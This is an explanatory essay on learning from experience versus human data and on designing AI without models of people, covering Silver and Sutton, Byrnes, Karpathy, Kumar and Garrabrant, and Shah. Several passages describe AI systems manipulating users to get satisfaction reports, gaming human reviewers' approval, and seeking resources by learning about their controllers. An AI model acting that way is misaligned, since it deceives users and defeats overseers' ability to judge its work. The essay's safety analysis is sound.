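The difference between gaining a new ability and making an existing one more reliable is also a matter of degree. Given enough games, a player that picks legal Go moves at random will play a perfect one. In that sense, AlphaGo Zero's training only raised the probability of play that its untrained network could already produce. But an ability that appears once in a billion attempts has no practical use, and training that makes it reliable can take a system past the people it learned from, whether or not the ability counts as new.

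### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect experience to matter far more than human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems are nearing the limit of what they can learn from human text in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. They point out that a system trained to reason like people of an earlier century would have learned their mistakes about physics. To find and correct those mistakes, it would have to act in the world and observe the results.

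They therefore want rewards to come from consequences, such as a measured heart rate or an exam result, rather than from an expert's opinion of a proposed action. People can still provide these rewards. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, and that report is a consequence of the recipe. But on tasks like this, the system still has to learn what people like.

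Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that Silver and Sutton's proposed rewards would give a very capable system reasons to deceive or manipulate its users. For instance, a system rewarded when a user reports being satisfied can follow the instrumental policy through its actions instead of its answers, by getting that report without doing what the user wanted.

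Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, made a different objection in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). Sutton often cites animals as examples of learning from experience, but evolution equips animals with a great deal at birth. Karpathy thinks training on human text does something similar, if cruder, for language models. AlphaGo Master fits his view fairly well, since it used human data and still became much better than any person. But Go has simple rules and a clear winner, and a system that learned about medicine or law from nothing would have far more to discover.

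### A checked proof and judged work

Two results from November 2026 show how far language models have come on tasks with and without a computable score. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

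No mathematician had to be able to judge or even read the steps. The model also could not have copied the proof from its training text, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

The Remote Labor Index uses tasks closer to the fuzzy ones in this report. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

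Neither result tests what imitation can do by itself, because developers also train such models on ratings and outcomes. Alpöge also guided the early work on the proof. The freelance score is also limited because human judges may miss flaws in the AI's work or the professional's. A fair test of pure imitation would use a base model with no further training and no text from other AI systems in its training data.

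Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). We would expect this gap if the best training signals come from results that a computer can check. The two November results are consistent with such a gap, but they are not on a common scale. The freelance score also rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, so open-ended work is improving quickly too, even if the strongest results are elsewhere.

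### The case for avoiding human models

A computer-checked proof is safe to accept even if the system that wrote it contains a lot of information about mathematicians, because Lean does not have their blind spots. People who check a system's work themselves lack this protection. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want an "independent audit", in which the information in the system overlaps as little as possible with the judgement used to assess its work.

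Suppose that half of their system's designs for a transport network are good, and that reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If the system has learned nothing about the reviewers, they might approve only 10 per cent of the bad designs, so 90 per cent of the approved designs would be good. If it has learned what reviewers like, they might approve 80 per cent of the bad designs, and only 53 per cent of the approved designs would be good. Their approval would then be much weaker evidence that a design is good, even though they are no less careful.

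Some of the problem would remain even without human models. Engineers who reject or adjust designs when they see flaws will also tend to keep designs whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection effect is much weaker, because engineers intervene only occasionally, whereas a system that models people can search constantly for what they will approve.

They also worry that a programming error could give a system the wrong goal, which would be more dangerous if the system knew what people want and how to fool them. In the simplest case, a reversed sign would make it pursue what people most dislike. A very detailed model of a person might even be capable of suffering.

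Garrabrant later came to think another reason was stronger. People may learn to recognise whether a system is thinking about physics or about human beings, but it would be much harder to tell whether a system thinking about human beings is trying to help or manipulate them. A rule against all modelling of people would therefore give overseers the best chance of noticing a violation.

Yudkowsky has similarly said that he would like a system that is superhuman at engineering but worse than people at modelling and manipulating people, if that is possible. Some existing systems partly fit this description. AlphaFold, for example, does the difficult scientific work of predicting the shapes of proteins without needing any information about scientists.

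Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* turns the idea into a design. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out limited tasks on request. The design would prevent a behaviourist genie from modelling minds, including its own and its programmers', in more detail than an approved list of simple models allows. It could still be extremely good at understanding materials and machines.

Building one would require a reliable way to tell when the system is modelling a person, even indirectly, for example by studying something that people have affected. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the system thinks about it, but Arbital points out that this would take constant vigilance, especially if the system needed approval for a new subject every second. A commenter on the page doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety, and thought that if a system became dangerous as soon as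 it started thinking about people, something was already deeply wrong with it.

### What avoiding them would cost

Rohin Shah's main objection is also about usefulness. He pictures a very large space of possible behaviours, where each bit of information about what people want rules out half of those that remain. Ten bits leave about one behaviour in a thousand, and twenty leave about one in a million. He argues that a useful system needs many bits, and that one that has them and interprets them correctly understands people well. On this view, safety measures such as a penalty for large effects on the world seem to need no human model only because they specify so little. They may stop a system from doing harm without getting it to do anything helpful.

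Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of this. They admit that it is hard to specify a complicated task without referring to what people want, and that a system which proves theorems does not by itself create a future that people would value. They conclude that developers should either model humans very well or not at all, depending on whether human modelling is a good idea, and so should choose early.

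Avoiding human models would also restrict oversight. Shah wants people to give a system feedback on its reasoning as well as its answers, so that training can select systems that are right for the right reasons. Such feedback carries information about people, so a system without human models would have to discover how to reason on its own, and its methods might be very hard to understand. Garrabrant agreed that this is a real danger. He thought the two risks were different enough that researchers should work on both, and that far fewer were working on systems without human models.

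Shah thought that a science system that knew nothing about people would be the safer choice if it were only somewhat more intelligent than they are, because it could hardly plan to deceive them. He was much more worried about a vastly more capable version. If its goals required more resources, it would have a reason to learn about the people who controlled those resources, and it might learn very quickly. Garrabrant did not want anyone to rely on such systems forever, and saw them as a way to put off the harder problem.

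Much of their disagreement was over how well people will be able to see what an AI system is thinking. Shah was fairly optimistic about this, so he preferred to improve the methods developers already use, though he still favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering over sales and marketing. Garrabrant suggested that if nobody had been concerned about safety, developers would have built systems that simply solve problems, with less reason to involve human judgement. Shah replied that they would have started using human feedback anyway, because it is so much easier than writing down a reward, and Garrabrant conceded that he was probably right.
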